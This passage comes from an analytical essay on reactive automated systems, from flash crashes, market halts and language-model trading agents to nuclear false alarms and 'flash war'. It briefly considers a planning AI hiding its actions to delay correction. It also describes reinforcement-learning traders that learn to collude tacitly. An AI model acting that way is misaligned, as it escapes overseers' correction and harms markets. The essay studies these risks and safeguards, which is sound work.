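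| European shares, 2 May 2022 | Stockholm's main index down as much as 8% | About 5 minutes | Mostly within minutes | A trader's cancellation of a mistaken order |
| Cryptocurrencies, 10–11 October 2025 | Bitcoin down about 14%, and forced closure of over $19 billion of positions | Less than a day | Partial, over several days | Fewer positions left to close |

The 1987 crash was the largest of these share crashes and the slowest to recover. Many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling as prices fall. In one simple version, an investor with $100 million sets a minimum of $80 million and holds shares worth four times the $20 million difference, or $80 million. If shares fall 10%, the investor has $92 million, which is only $12 million above the minimum. The investor can now hold only $48 million in shares, so must sell $24 million of the remaining $72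 million. The presidential task force that investigated the crash put much of the blame on a few institutions that sold in this way regardless of price. People carried out many of these sales themselves, so simple rules can cause a cascade of selling without fast computers.

In 2014 yields on US government bonds fell and their prices rose, since a bond's price moves in the opposite direction to its yield. The market as a whole lost no value, but anyone who bought at the peak lost money within minutes. Five US agencies examined the episode and found no single cause.

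The $19 billion in the cryptocurrency case is the total value of the positions that were closed, so it too overstates what traders lost. Traders on these exchanges often borrow most of what they invest, and the exchange automatically closes a position when the trader's own money is nearly gone. A trader who puts in $1,000 and borrows $9,000 adds $10,000 to the total when this happens, but loses about $1,000. The forced sales can set off a cascade, as margin calls can.

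Most flash crashes are much smaller. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, looked for them in 2013 trading records for 37 large French companies. They counted a crash when a share's price trended downward far too strongly to be explained by its usual random movement. They found 148, an average of four per company. In one, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered.

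Bellia and colleagues could identify high-frequency traders in the records, and found that these firms used up liquidity during the crashes while slower traders supplied it. Some firms that the exchange paid to supply liquidity started selling too, especially when several shares crashed at once. Kirilenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern in 2010. The two studies cover different markets and classify traders differently, so both may be right.

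### The slower fall of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, American shares lost about $3 trillion in market value and the Dow fell 1,833 points, according to International Business Times UK's *Stock Markets Plunge as Dow Sheds 1,833 Points* (2026). Investors had begun to doubt that spending on AI would pay off. The available estimates indicate that rule-based funds amplified the fall, though they did not start it.

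Leveraged funds, which promise investors a multiple of each day's return, were among the sellers. A fund with $100 million of its investors' money and a promise of twice the return holds $200 million of shares. After a 5% fall the shares are worth $190 million and the investors' money is down to $90 million. The fund now needs only $180 million of shares, so it sells $10 million. In general,

required sale = L(L − 1) × investors' money × fall in price,

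where *L* is the promised multiple. With a multiple of three, the fund sells $30 million. A fund that promises the opposite of the market's return has *L* = −1, and it also sells $10 million. Funds that bet on a rise and funds that bet on a fall therefore push prices the same way.

Morgan Stanley estimated that leveraged funds had to sell $57 billion of American shares that day, the most since its data began in 2007, according to 金融界's *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026). Nomura had estimated that at the funds' peak size in June, each 1% move in their holdings required about $10 billion of trading, according to 张's *杠杆资金正在绑架AI行情？*. The two estimates are consistent if the funds' holdings, concentrated in AI shares, fell by 5% or 6%.

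Even if every dollar of those sales had taken five dollars off the market's value, they would account for less than a tenth of the $3 trillion. But volatility-control funds were selling over a longer period, following a rule to hold fewer shares when prices swing more. A fund that aims for swings of 10% a year sells half its shares if the market's swings double from 10% to 20%. These funds sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

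Small investors also sold individual shares on 5 November. Their net sales had reached $338 million with less than an hour of trading left, but late buying cut the day's total to $151 million, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026).

This resembled the cascades above but was not a flash crash, because there was news to explain it, it unfolded over days and weeks, and prices did not quickly recover. According to Kawa (2026), in *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*, a further fall later that month took the S&P 500 into a correction, usually defined as a drop of at least 10% from a recent high.

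### Pauses and price bands for single shares

American exchanges already had market-wide halts in 2010, but the crash on 6 May did not trigger them. The first halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell a little over 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. under the rules of the time.

Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on automatic pauses for individual shares. In the first version, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. These pauses could prevent a long fall, but not the first absurd trade. From 2013 the exchanges replaced them with price bands, which block trades outside a range around the average price of the last five minutes. For most large companies the range is 5% either way, so a share averaging $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the best offers stay at the edge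 of the range for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

Under this rule, Accenture could not have gone from about $40 to one cent in three minutes. But bands do not stop smaller crashes. The Paris exchange had its own limits in 2013, and Bellia and colleagues found 148 crashes, none of which triggered them. They conclude that the limits were ineffective at preventing flash crashes. This is true of the small crashes in their sample, but exchanges set such limits to catch larger moves, and the study cannot show how many of those the limits prevented.

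The best-known evidence that trading pauses can add to disorder comes from 24 August 2015. American shares opened sharply lower that morning after a fall in China. Over the day, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to a research note by SEC staff. Many of the funds were exchange-traded funds. Arbitrage normally keeps the price of such a fund close to the value of the shares it holds. But with many shares late to open and trading in others paused, arbitrageurs could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a further fall. Some withdrew, fund prices dropped further, and the drop set off more pauses.

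The bands could also slow the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 has dropped to $70. A band of 10% around the recent price lets it rise only to $77 before risking another pause, so it may take several pauses to get back to $100. We can't conclude from the number of pauses alone that the pauses made things worse, since the funds in the most trouble would have had the most pauses anyway. But the exchanges took the problem seriously enough to change how they reopen trading after a pause.

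Something similar happened to sterling in 2016. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in sterling futures during the fall, but currency trading continued elsewhere. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, later reported that the pause seemed to have made some firms pull back from the main market, because their programs used the futures price as a guide. A pause in one market can therefore reduce liquidity in another.

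### Market-wide halts

The United States introduced market-wide trading halts in response to the 1987 crash. Under rules in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two levels do not apply near the close. Exchanges used the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On one of those days, 16 March, the index still closed 12% down. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it can do little if investors have good reason to think that shares are worth less.

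A halt at a known level can also encourage selling. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market fell 5% and trading stopped. The fall reached 7% within about two minutes of trading resuming, so the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Investors who expected an early close had a reason to sell before it. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

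Halts can still be useful despite these failures. The levels that triggered halts in China were close together in a market where such falls were common, whereas the gap between 7% and 13% in the United States gives prices room to settle. Halts also suit flash crashes better than falls like that of March 2020, because the problem in a flash crash is a temporary shortage of buyers. A few minutes, or even the five seconds of the 2010 pause, may be enough for some buyers to return.

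### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can also undo trades after a crash. In 2010 they set the threshold at a price move of 60%, but chose it only after the event. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who sold one for $17 did not. FOW notes that the exchanges let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand.

Cancelling trades can discourage the buyers that a falling market needs. Suppose an arbitrageur buys a fund's shares at a very low price and, at the same time, sells short the shares that the fund holds. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the arbitrageur is left with a short position that may lose money. According to the joint report, reprinted in *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010), uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to supply liquidity. In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules for deciding which trades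 to cancel.

Clearer rules also establish who pays for a mistake. In 2012 the exchange refused to cancel most of Knight's trades, so Knight paid for its own mistake, which gives other firms a reason to test their software.

### Kill switches and order limits

A kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones, works well when a single system malfunctions. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, so if the loss grew steadily, a switch used after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million instead of $460 million. The market access rule already required controls against mistaken orders, but firms still have to build them well and know when to use them.

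In the European case of 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but made a mistake on an order screen and created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The controls and the cancellation stopped over 99% of the mistaken order, but the shares sold still disrupted markets across Europe.

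Kill switches are more dangerous when a failure comes from programs interacting. Each automatic shutdown on 6 May 2010 may have protected the firm that used it, but together the shutdowns helped cause the second collapse. Regulators who want firms to stop faulty programs quickly therefore also have to consider what happens if all the firms stop at once.

Another approach is to restrict aggressive short-term trading when liquidity is most vulnerable. In 2014 the SEC's chair asked staff to draft such a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. The rule would be hard to write because a firm selling quickly to stay within its inventory limit can look much like one trying to profit from falling prices.

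### No algorithm tried to avoid a halt

None of these cases shows any sign that an algorithm tried to get around a safeguard. The selling algorithm of 2010 kept using the same formula after the five-second pause. Power Peg ran for 45 minutes because Knight's staff could not find the fault, which the program did nothing to hide.

Carlsmith draws a similar contrast between ordinary accidents and power-seeking. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or resist the cleanup. Trading algorithms resemble the contamination in this respect, although they act much faster. Stopping them was sometimes difficult, but it did not require outwitting them. Prices could recover once the algorithms stopped, but a halt would be much less useful against harm that it could not reverse.

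In 2010, programs sent orders to other exchanges when the New York Stock Exchange went into its slower trading mode. This was the closest any program came to evasion, but a program that sends orders wherever they will trade soonest would have done the same if a broken cable had slowed the exchange. Chinese investors showed more foresight in January 2016. They could predict a trading halt and sell before it, which brought the halt on sooner.

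## Could a reactive system cause damage that cannot be undone?

In principle, a reactive system could kill everyone if people connected it to powerful enough weapons and let it fire by itself. Nothing like this has happened. The strongest cases are a thought experiment about a doomsday machine, a forecast of wars between automated weapons, and real nuclear false alarms that ended without a launch. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

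### The doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the research institute RAND, described an imaginary doomsday machine in a 1960 book, excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, a country would build a device that could destroy all human life and bury it thousands of feet underground. A computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. The rule would be:

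fire if at least five nuclear bombs have exploded over the country.

The machine follows a reactive policy as simple as the 9% rule. Its purpose is to deter an attack, so by the time it fires, deterrence has failed and firing gains nothing. A planner with the goal of protecting Americans would therefore not fire. An enemy who expected that might risk an attack, so the threat is more credible if the machine cannot call off the retaliation.

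Kahn also imagined a version with a computer that was "well-informed" about world affairs. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected one. This computer would need far better perception than the first machine, but it would not need to compare the results of different responses to recognise a forbidden act. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine. Each side's list would probably begin by forbidding the other side's machine, so the two machines could destroy the world while both worked as designed.

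Kahn found that people unanimously rejected the idea, and he rejected it too, because a failure would kill too many people with no chance for anyone to intervene. He also mentioned coding errors as an important technical problem.

The closest real counterpart is the Soviet system Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which could send launch orders directly to missile silos. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that a reserve command post could give the order if leaders had authorised it in advance, nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership was lost. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but it lacked support, and the system always required someone in the chain of command to assess the situation.

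### Nuclear false alarms

At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The North American Aerospace Defense Command, which received data from all the warning satellites and radars, reported that none of them had detected an attack. The alert still lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

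The cause was a 47-cent computer chip that randomly inserted the digit 2 into messages giving the number of incoming missiles. NORAD sent these messages constantly to the other command centres, partly to check that the circuits worked. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, and kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the other centres had formally closed their discussion of the alarm.

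On both days, people mostly followed their procedures, although they had evidence that the display was wrong. The crews' actions were reversible, but putting a person in charge did not ensure a quick correction.

A clearer example of people declining to follow a procedure comes from the Soviet Union in the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent an automatic order for combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Podvig reports that staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order. The remaining centre put its unit on alert.

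The most famous alarm came in September 1983, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve more missiles and reported the alarm as false. According to the Arms Control Association, Petrov later said he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but Podvig thinks the alarm probably went up the chain of command automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment.

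Accounts differ on how close this came to war. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe a series of "disturbing close calls" since 1945. The Hindu quotes their finding that individuals had several times prevented a launch, "often in disobedience of protocol". Podvig considers the danger in 1983 somewhat exaggerated. In his view, Soviet commanders would probably have recognised the error anyway, and at most they would have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order.

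The alarms happened, but whether an automatic system would have started a war depends on the system's rule. A rule to launch whenever a display showed at least 100 missiles would have fired twice in June 1980. It would also have fired in November 1979, when someone accidentally fed test data into the American warning system and, according to the Arms Control Association, the computers reported 2,200 missiles. A rule that also required satellites and radars to detect the missiles would not have fired in 1980 or 1983. Kahn's rule would not have fired on any of these occasions, because no bombs exploded.

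A reactive system with a strict enough trigger can therefore be fairly safe against false alarms. But a system that waits for explosions can't respond until the enemy's missiles have landed. The United States has instead kept the option of launching on warning since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), despite repeated criticism that this risks an accidental launch.

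### Flash war

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compares the 2010 crash with a possible war between automated weapons. He points out that rival trading firms don't share their algorithms, so nobody can test how the programs will interact, and militaries have even stronger reasons for secrecy. An exchange can halt all trading, but war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'".

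He later used the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can control. Suppose two countries patrol a border with armed drones, and each drone is programmed to answer every strike with two of its own. One mistaken strike leads to two, then four, and the tenth round of replies has 1,024 strikes. If each round takes a minute, the generals have ten minutes to work out what is happening and reach an agreement with an enemy they may not trust.

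Scharre expects flash war to be decades away. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he noted that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely. He worries that competition will push armies to automate even if they would prefer not to, because the slower side loses. He also observed that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war and trust them to work out what that means. That instruction is hard to express as a fixed rule.

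The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes circuit breakers for military AI, like those used in the stock market. The systems would automatically restrict their own operations when fighting passed a set intensity. This could stop one side's mistake from growing. But a country that restricts its weapons while the enemy's keep firing may lose the battle, so the safeguard works best if both sides adopt it and each can check that the other has.

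The American research organisation CNA argues in *AI and Autonomy in War* that common concerns about autonomous weapons overlook the other checks in the larger process through which militaries use weapons, and that the real risk is low. This is a good reason not to assume that a single faulty drone would start a war. The argument is less reassuring in Scharre's scenario, where armies have automated much of that process to save time.

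Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first incident, the Patriot misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, the system for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. In the second, interference produced a false missile track. The operator switched the battery to "ready" without realising, or remembering, that it was in a mode that would then fire automatically, and its missile hit an American F/A-18.

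Halting the system could not reverse those deaths, but operators regained control before the errors could spread. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the first mistake many times.

Flash war is a less clear counterexample than Kahn's machine because future drones may well plan, for instance by choosing among routes or targets. However, a rule to return fire is enough to cause the escalation without any planning.

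### What sets the scale of harm

Four factors largely determine how much damage a system can do without planning: the power connected to it, its speed relative to human response, its coupling to other systems, and whether anyone can reverse the result. Scharre's concept of damage potential, the harm a system could do before a person corrects it, covers the first two and part of the third. A simple version is

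harm = h × n × (the smaller of r × t and m).

Here *h* is the harm from each mistaken action and *n* is the number of identical systems that fail together. Each system acts *r* times a minute until somebody stops it after *t* minutes or it runs out of ammunition after *m* actions.

Suppose 50 missile batteries share a software fault. Each carries 16 missiles and fires one a minute. The batteries fire 100 missiles if people stop them after two minutes, and all 800 if people take 20 minutes. If an operator at each battery must approve every shot and notices the error after the first, the total is 50. These totals leave out other systems' responses, which can make the number much larger in a flash war.

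| Case | Did it happen? | Power connected | Time for people to respond | Coupling | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 crash | Yes | Large trading accounts | Minutes | Tight across markets | Mostly |
| Knight Capital | Yes | One firm's money and credit | 45 minutes, but staff could not find the fault | Mainly within one firm | Partly, at great cost |
| Patriot shoot-downs | Yes | One battery's missiles | Very little | Loose between batteries | No |
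| June 1980 alarms | Yes, without a launch | Nuclear forces, through human orders | Minutes | Tight from display to bomber crews, looser from crews to launch | Yes |
| Flash war | No | Two or more armed forces | Too little | Tight between enemies | No |
| Doomsday machine | No, a thought experiment | Enough to kill everyone | None after the trigger | Tight from sensors to bomb | No |

Planning can change the four factors, although it is not one of them. A planner might hide its actions to delay correction, or acquire more weapons. A reactive system normally has only the power that people or circumstances have given it.

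### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He developed this idea, called normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where equipment faults, human errors and poor design choices, each minor by itself, combined in a way nobody had foreseen. "Normal" means that accidents are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

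Perrow identified two conditions, complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions are sequences of events that operators do not expect and cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the output of one part feeds straight into another, with little slack or time to intervene. Operators have time to work out what has gone wrong in a complex system if it is loosely coupled, and they can at least predict what will happen next in a tightly coupled system if it is simple. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, they cannot predict what will happen next and have little time to work out what has gone wrong.

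Perrow also argued that safety measures can cause accidents by adding complexity or making people overconfident. The NORAD message is an example, since its designers sent missile counts continuously to check the circuits, which created a new way for a false attack to appear on the displays. To Podvig, nuclear command systems in general seem to have both of Perrow's properties.

The claim that accidents are inevitable says little without a rate. If a system has a probability *p* of a catastrophic accident each year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one in *N* years is

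1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If *p* is 1%, the cumulative probability is about 39% over 50 years and 63% over 100. If *p* is 0.01%, it is about 0.5% over 50 years. We can use Perrow's theory to identify systems that may be dangerous, but not to determine which of these figures is closer for any of them.

The theory matters more when an accident is irreversible. Nuclear power became much safer after Three Mile Island, largely because engineers learned from the accident. Nobody would survive to learn from a doomsday machine's first mistake. People can learn from false alarms, but Podvig notes that secrecy limits how much nuclear organisations learn from them.

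### Can good organisations prevent them?

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, are more hopeful. These organisations do dangerous work with few accidents. They look hard for small failures, avoid simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let experts take charge in an emergency regardless of rank.

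One weakness of this research is that it selects organisations known for their safety. Many are also public bodies without competitors, so they don't lose business by being cautious. Min and Borch therefore asked whether the same practices could work in algorithmic trading, where competition is intense.

They drew on 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also studied Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that used machine learning to choose its trading strategies. They interviewed 18 people there, visited three times, and read 324 pages of internal documents.

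In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading in the United States. The cables' operator had placed them far apart so that a single accident would not disable both. The trading program kept running on a server near Chicago, but staff could no longer supervise it closely. They tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it was not good enough, and used the kill switch to stop all trading. They later investigated the causes and reviewed their own response.

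Min and Borch consider this a good example of high-reliability practice, since the firm stopped trading before it had lost any money. But the firm took almost 30 minutes to use the switch. Staff might have moved faster if the program had been losing money, but Knight's entire accident lasted only 45 minutes. They conclude that fast systems need automatic safeguards as well as careful people.

More worryingly, Min and Borch find that careful firms can make a market less stable, as they did in 2010 when their programs shut down automatically. Some programs stopped trading because the New York Stock Exchange's public price data, which arrived more than 20 seconds late on average for several shares, did not match the exchange's faster private feed. Min and Borch therefore want regulators to address the links between firms as well as each firm's safety practices. For example, regulators could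 require market makers to keep trading in turbulent periods, though a firm would still need to be able to stop a faulty program.

The study describes how one careful firm worked, but does not measure whether firms like it have fewer accidents. That firm, Tyler Capital, let the researchers use its name and hoped to set an industry standard, so it may be unusually careful. Perrow's critics are probably right that good management prevents many accidents. But for a system that could end humanity, they would have to show that the remaining risk was extremely small, and a good record in other industries cannot establish that.

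### Did people plan the danger?

A defender of the agentic planning criterion can reply that people did the planning in these cases. Somebody would have to design Kahn's machine, choose the five-bomb trigger and connect it to the explosives. This correctly explains where the machine's power would come from, but it does not successfully defend the criterion, because human foresight does not make the machine or the trading programs planners. If it did, every thermostat and landmine would be a planner too, and the criterion would exclude almost nothing.

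The reply also assumes that someone planned the dangerous connection. Nobody planned to connect Power Peg to live orders in 2012. In a flash war, each government would have planned its own weapons and rules of engagement, but neither would have planned the feedback loop between the two sides.

The danger is easier to see when we consider a whole system. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argues in a passage published by Consortium News that the United States and Russia each already have a real doomsday machine, by which he means a system of people, machines, institutions, plans and training that could destroy civilisation after a warning or during a conflict. Such a system includes many planners, but it could still cause a war that none of them wanted.

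A government can also reduce the danger by changing the larger unit. It can require independent sensors to agree, delay a launch, or give more people the authority to refuse an order. These measures change what a warning can trigger, whether or not the computer that produces it plans. They are easier to apply to a single doomsday machine than to a flash war. An inspector could trace the wires from Kahn's sensors to the bomb, but in a flash war half of the loop would belong to the enemy.

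## Do these failures go away when the traders can plan?

Foresight would prevent some crashes, but it can also start others or speed them up. If the selling algorithm of 2010 had predicted the effect of its orders, it could have slowed down as buyers disappeared. But a trader who expects a crash may do best by selling before everybody else, which helps cause it. The evidence on traders that learn or reason is recent and comes mostly from simulations. It gives little reason to expect that cleverer traders will make markets stable.

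### Language models in a simulated market

Developers now build trading agents around large language models, which read prices and news and decide what to trade. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three such models trade, then filled a simulated market with hundreds of agents that traded as the models did.

Each model first received 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. The descriptions covered every combination of nine recent price changes (from −6% to +6%), three stocks, an alarming headline or none, and an investor who had just bought or was already 3% down. The investor always held 300 shares. The model had to answer buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

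Without a headline, the three models behaved differently from one another. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and the investor was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash bought in up to 67% of cases after some price falls if the investor had only just bought, but it sold in up to 33% of cases if the investor was losing money. When shown a false headline, all three usually sold everything, and 300 agents copying any one of them were enough to crash the simulated market.

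The market has a single share, worth $100, and runs for an hour in steps of one second. In each step,

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise.

Here λ is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004 and can grow fivefold when prices swing, which imitates how liquidity disappeared in 2010. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate for every dollar it is above.

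To create a crash like the one in 2010, Wang and Saxena added a program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price drops until the value traders buy as fast as the program sells, so the fall should be about 733/80, or $9.17. In the simulation, the price fell 9.2%.

They then added 400 agents with 300 shares each. Each agent made one decision every four minutes, the time a decision takes in TradingAgents, a published design in which several language-model "analysts" and "managers" confer before a trade. It bought or sold with the probabilities measured for its model in the same situation, and it always sold all its shares in one order. With DeepSeek's probabilities, the average fall grew from 9.2% to 17.3%.

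Most of the increase follows from the same arithmetic. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares within four minutes, together they sell 500 shares a second. Adding the program's 733 shares a second would take the price about $15.40 below its value. The rest of the increase probably comes from large orders arriving unevenly in a thin market, since the fall was only 13.4% when the researchers kept λ constant.

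Gemini's agents deepened the crash only slightly, to 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect because they did not react to price changes. DeepSeek's agents could also turn a small shock into a crash. With 300 of them in the market, a sale that otherwise lowered the price by 2.6% led to a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs.

The probabilities for each situation come from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the large crash to between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases. The Gemini results were far less stable. With 800 agents, the small shock became a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the sample.

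A model's instructions also mattered. The researchers gave the agents five investor personalities, including a cautious retiree, a value investor and a momentum trader, who follows recent price trends. This made DeepSeek's agents less dangerous than before, with a price fall of 14.1%, but it made Luna's more dangerous, with a fall of 12.7%, because the momentum traders sold when the price dropped.

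### Halts and limits outside the model

Two simple controls removed the agents' effect on the crash, and neither relied on the language model. An automatic halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually fast within a minute. A hard loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. With either control and 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 9.2% because of the original sale.

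The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what happens when the agent reaches it. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss order that sold the agent's shares at the same 3% loss, instead of stopping it from trading. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price then fell by more than half because each round of sales triggered the next, evidently with a loop gain above 1.

The simulation suggests that panic is a bigger danger to investors than a halt that might trap them in a share that is losing value for good reason. When the share's true value dropped by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With both controls, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

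The halt also interrupts trading in calm markets. In an average calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Regulators already require brokers and trading firms to have comparable limits for ordinary algorithms. But none of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that works without waiting for the model, and none of the seven with published code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, so a broker that used one might add its own limits.

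### Did the agents plan?

The simulated agents were reactive policies. Each looked up the probability of each possible order, given the latest price change and its investor's gain or loss, then drew an order at random according to those probabilities.

The language models that supplied the probabilities are harder to classify. A model might have predicted the results of buying, selling and holding before it answered. But the market description it was given did not mention the order book, other agents or the effect of its own sale on the price, so even a perfect planner could not have learned from it that hundreds of others were about to sell. DeepSeek's choices also resemble a stop-loss order with some randomness added, and assuming that it had a plan would hardly improve our predictions of them. In Carlsmith's terms, the models may be able to plan, but these answers are weak evidence that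 they acted on a plan.

Wang and Saxena replaced the table with live decisions in one test, which took 10,003 calls to Luna. Crashes were as common as before. However, the test used the false headline, and Luna does not sell on price changes alone, so the test does not show whether a live DeepSeek model would keep selling into a crash it was making worse.

Some other trading agents do plan. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies and sorts the agents' reasoning into reactive, reflective and planning-driven kinds. A planning agent may, for example, propose several trades and check them by looking ahead before it sends an order, which takes time. An agent that decided once every four minutes would have acted only once or twice during the E-mini's fall from 2:41 to 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May 2010, so planning would have had little chance to help.

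### Programs that learn to collude

Traders can also coordinate in harmful ways without any agreement. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises research by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on simulated speculators that learn to trade by reinforcement learning. Each speculator has private information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade on it aggressively, the price soon reflects what they know and their profits shrink. The speculators learned to trade less aggressively, which kept their profits above the competitive level, although they did not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

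The programs could collude in two ways. One was a price-trigger strategy, in which a program avoids trading aggressively as long as prices look normal. A large price move suggests that somebody has traded aggressively, and the program responds by doing the same for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. The other was a flaw in how the programs learned. A program that abandons a strategy after a few unlucky results may never try it again, and if all the programs abandon aggressive trading, they all profit.

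Neither way of colluding requires the program to look ahead while it is running. A program can learn by trial and error that holding back is profitable, and end up following a fixed rule. In these simulations, collusion reduced liquidity, which leaves a market more exposed to a crash.

Learning does not always destabilise prices. In a later study by Dou and colleagues, learning arbitrageurs traded in a market with a bubble, where prices had risen far above the asset's value. Depending on the market, they either failed to coordinate, which stabilised prices, or learned to ride it together, which made the bubble worse.

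### Do language models act too much alike?

Herding means that traders act alike, either because they copy one another or because they respond to the same information in the same way. More capable models may not herd less. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which language models read the same misleading commentary and mispriced an asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike.

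They also cite a finding that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has errors with the same correlation, ρ (rho), then *n* of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. A value of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies that ρ is about 0.68. A thousand such forecasters would be worth about 1.5, so adding more of them would barely help. A market of a million investors advised by similar models could therefore have much less variety than it seems to.

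People with sophisticated models have had the same trouble. In August 2007, one or more large funds that picked shares by computer had to sell quickly. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how the sales moved prices and caused losses at many other funds, whose only connection to the sellers was that they had built similar portfolios. The people running these funds could plan, but each fund's risk depended on its competitors' holdings, which it could not see.

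### How foresight can speed up a crash

Suppose ten traders each hold one block of a company's shares. The shares trade at $100, and all ten expect them to be worth $102 next week. Each block sold lowers the price by $1. The traders have all borrowed money, and their lenders will make them sell if the price falls to $95.

A trader who expects four or fewer of the others to sell should wait for $102. A trader who expects five or more to sell should sell immediately, because the price will fall to $95 and the lender will then force a sale at that price or lower. If all ten sell immediately, they receive $95.50 a share on average. Anyone who waits while the other nine sell gets $91. Each trader is therefore right to sell if the others are selling, even though they would all have done better by holding.

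Stop-loss orders at $95 would not trigger until some other event lowered the price by $5. The planners can crash the market without any such event if each expects the others to sell. Better reasoning does not determine whether they hold or sell, because expecting everyone to hold and expecting everyone to sell can both turn out to be accurate. Chinese investors faced a similar choice in January 2016, when many sold early because they expected a trading halt.

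Foresight helps if the trader also has money to spare and no lender to worry about. An eleventh trader with plenty of cash could buy at $96, expecting to make $6 a share, and might stop the fall before the price reached $95. If the others knew about this trader in advance, they would have less reason to sell.

A planner may also make a fall worse on purpose. Suppose a fund has to sell three blocks of shares, which would lower the price from $100 to $97. A trader who predicts this can sell one block short at $100, which lowers the price to $99. The fund's sales then lower it to $96, where the trader buys the block back for a profit of $4 a share. The low is $96 instead of $97, and in a market full of stop-loss orders the extra $1 fall could set off more sales.

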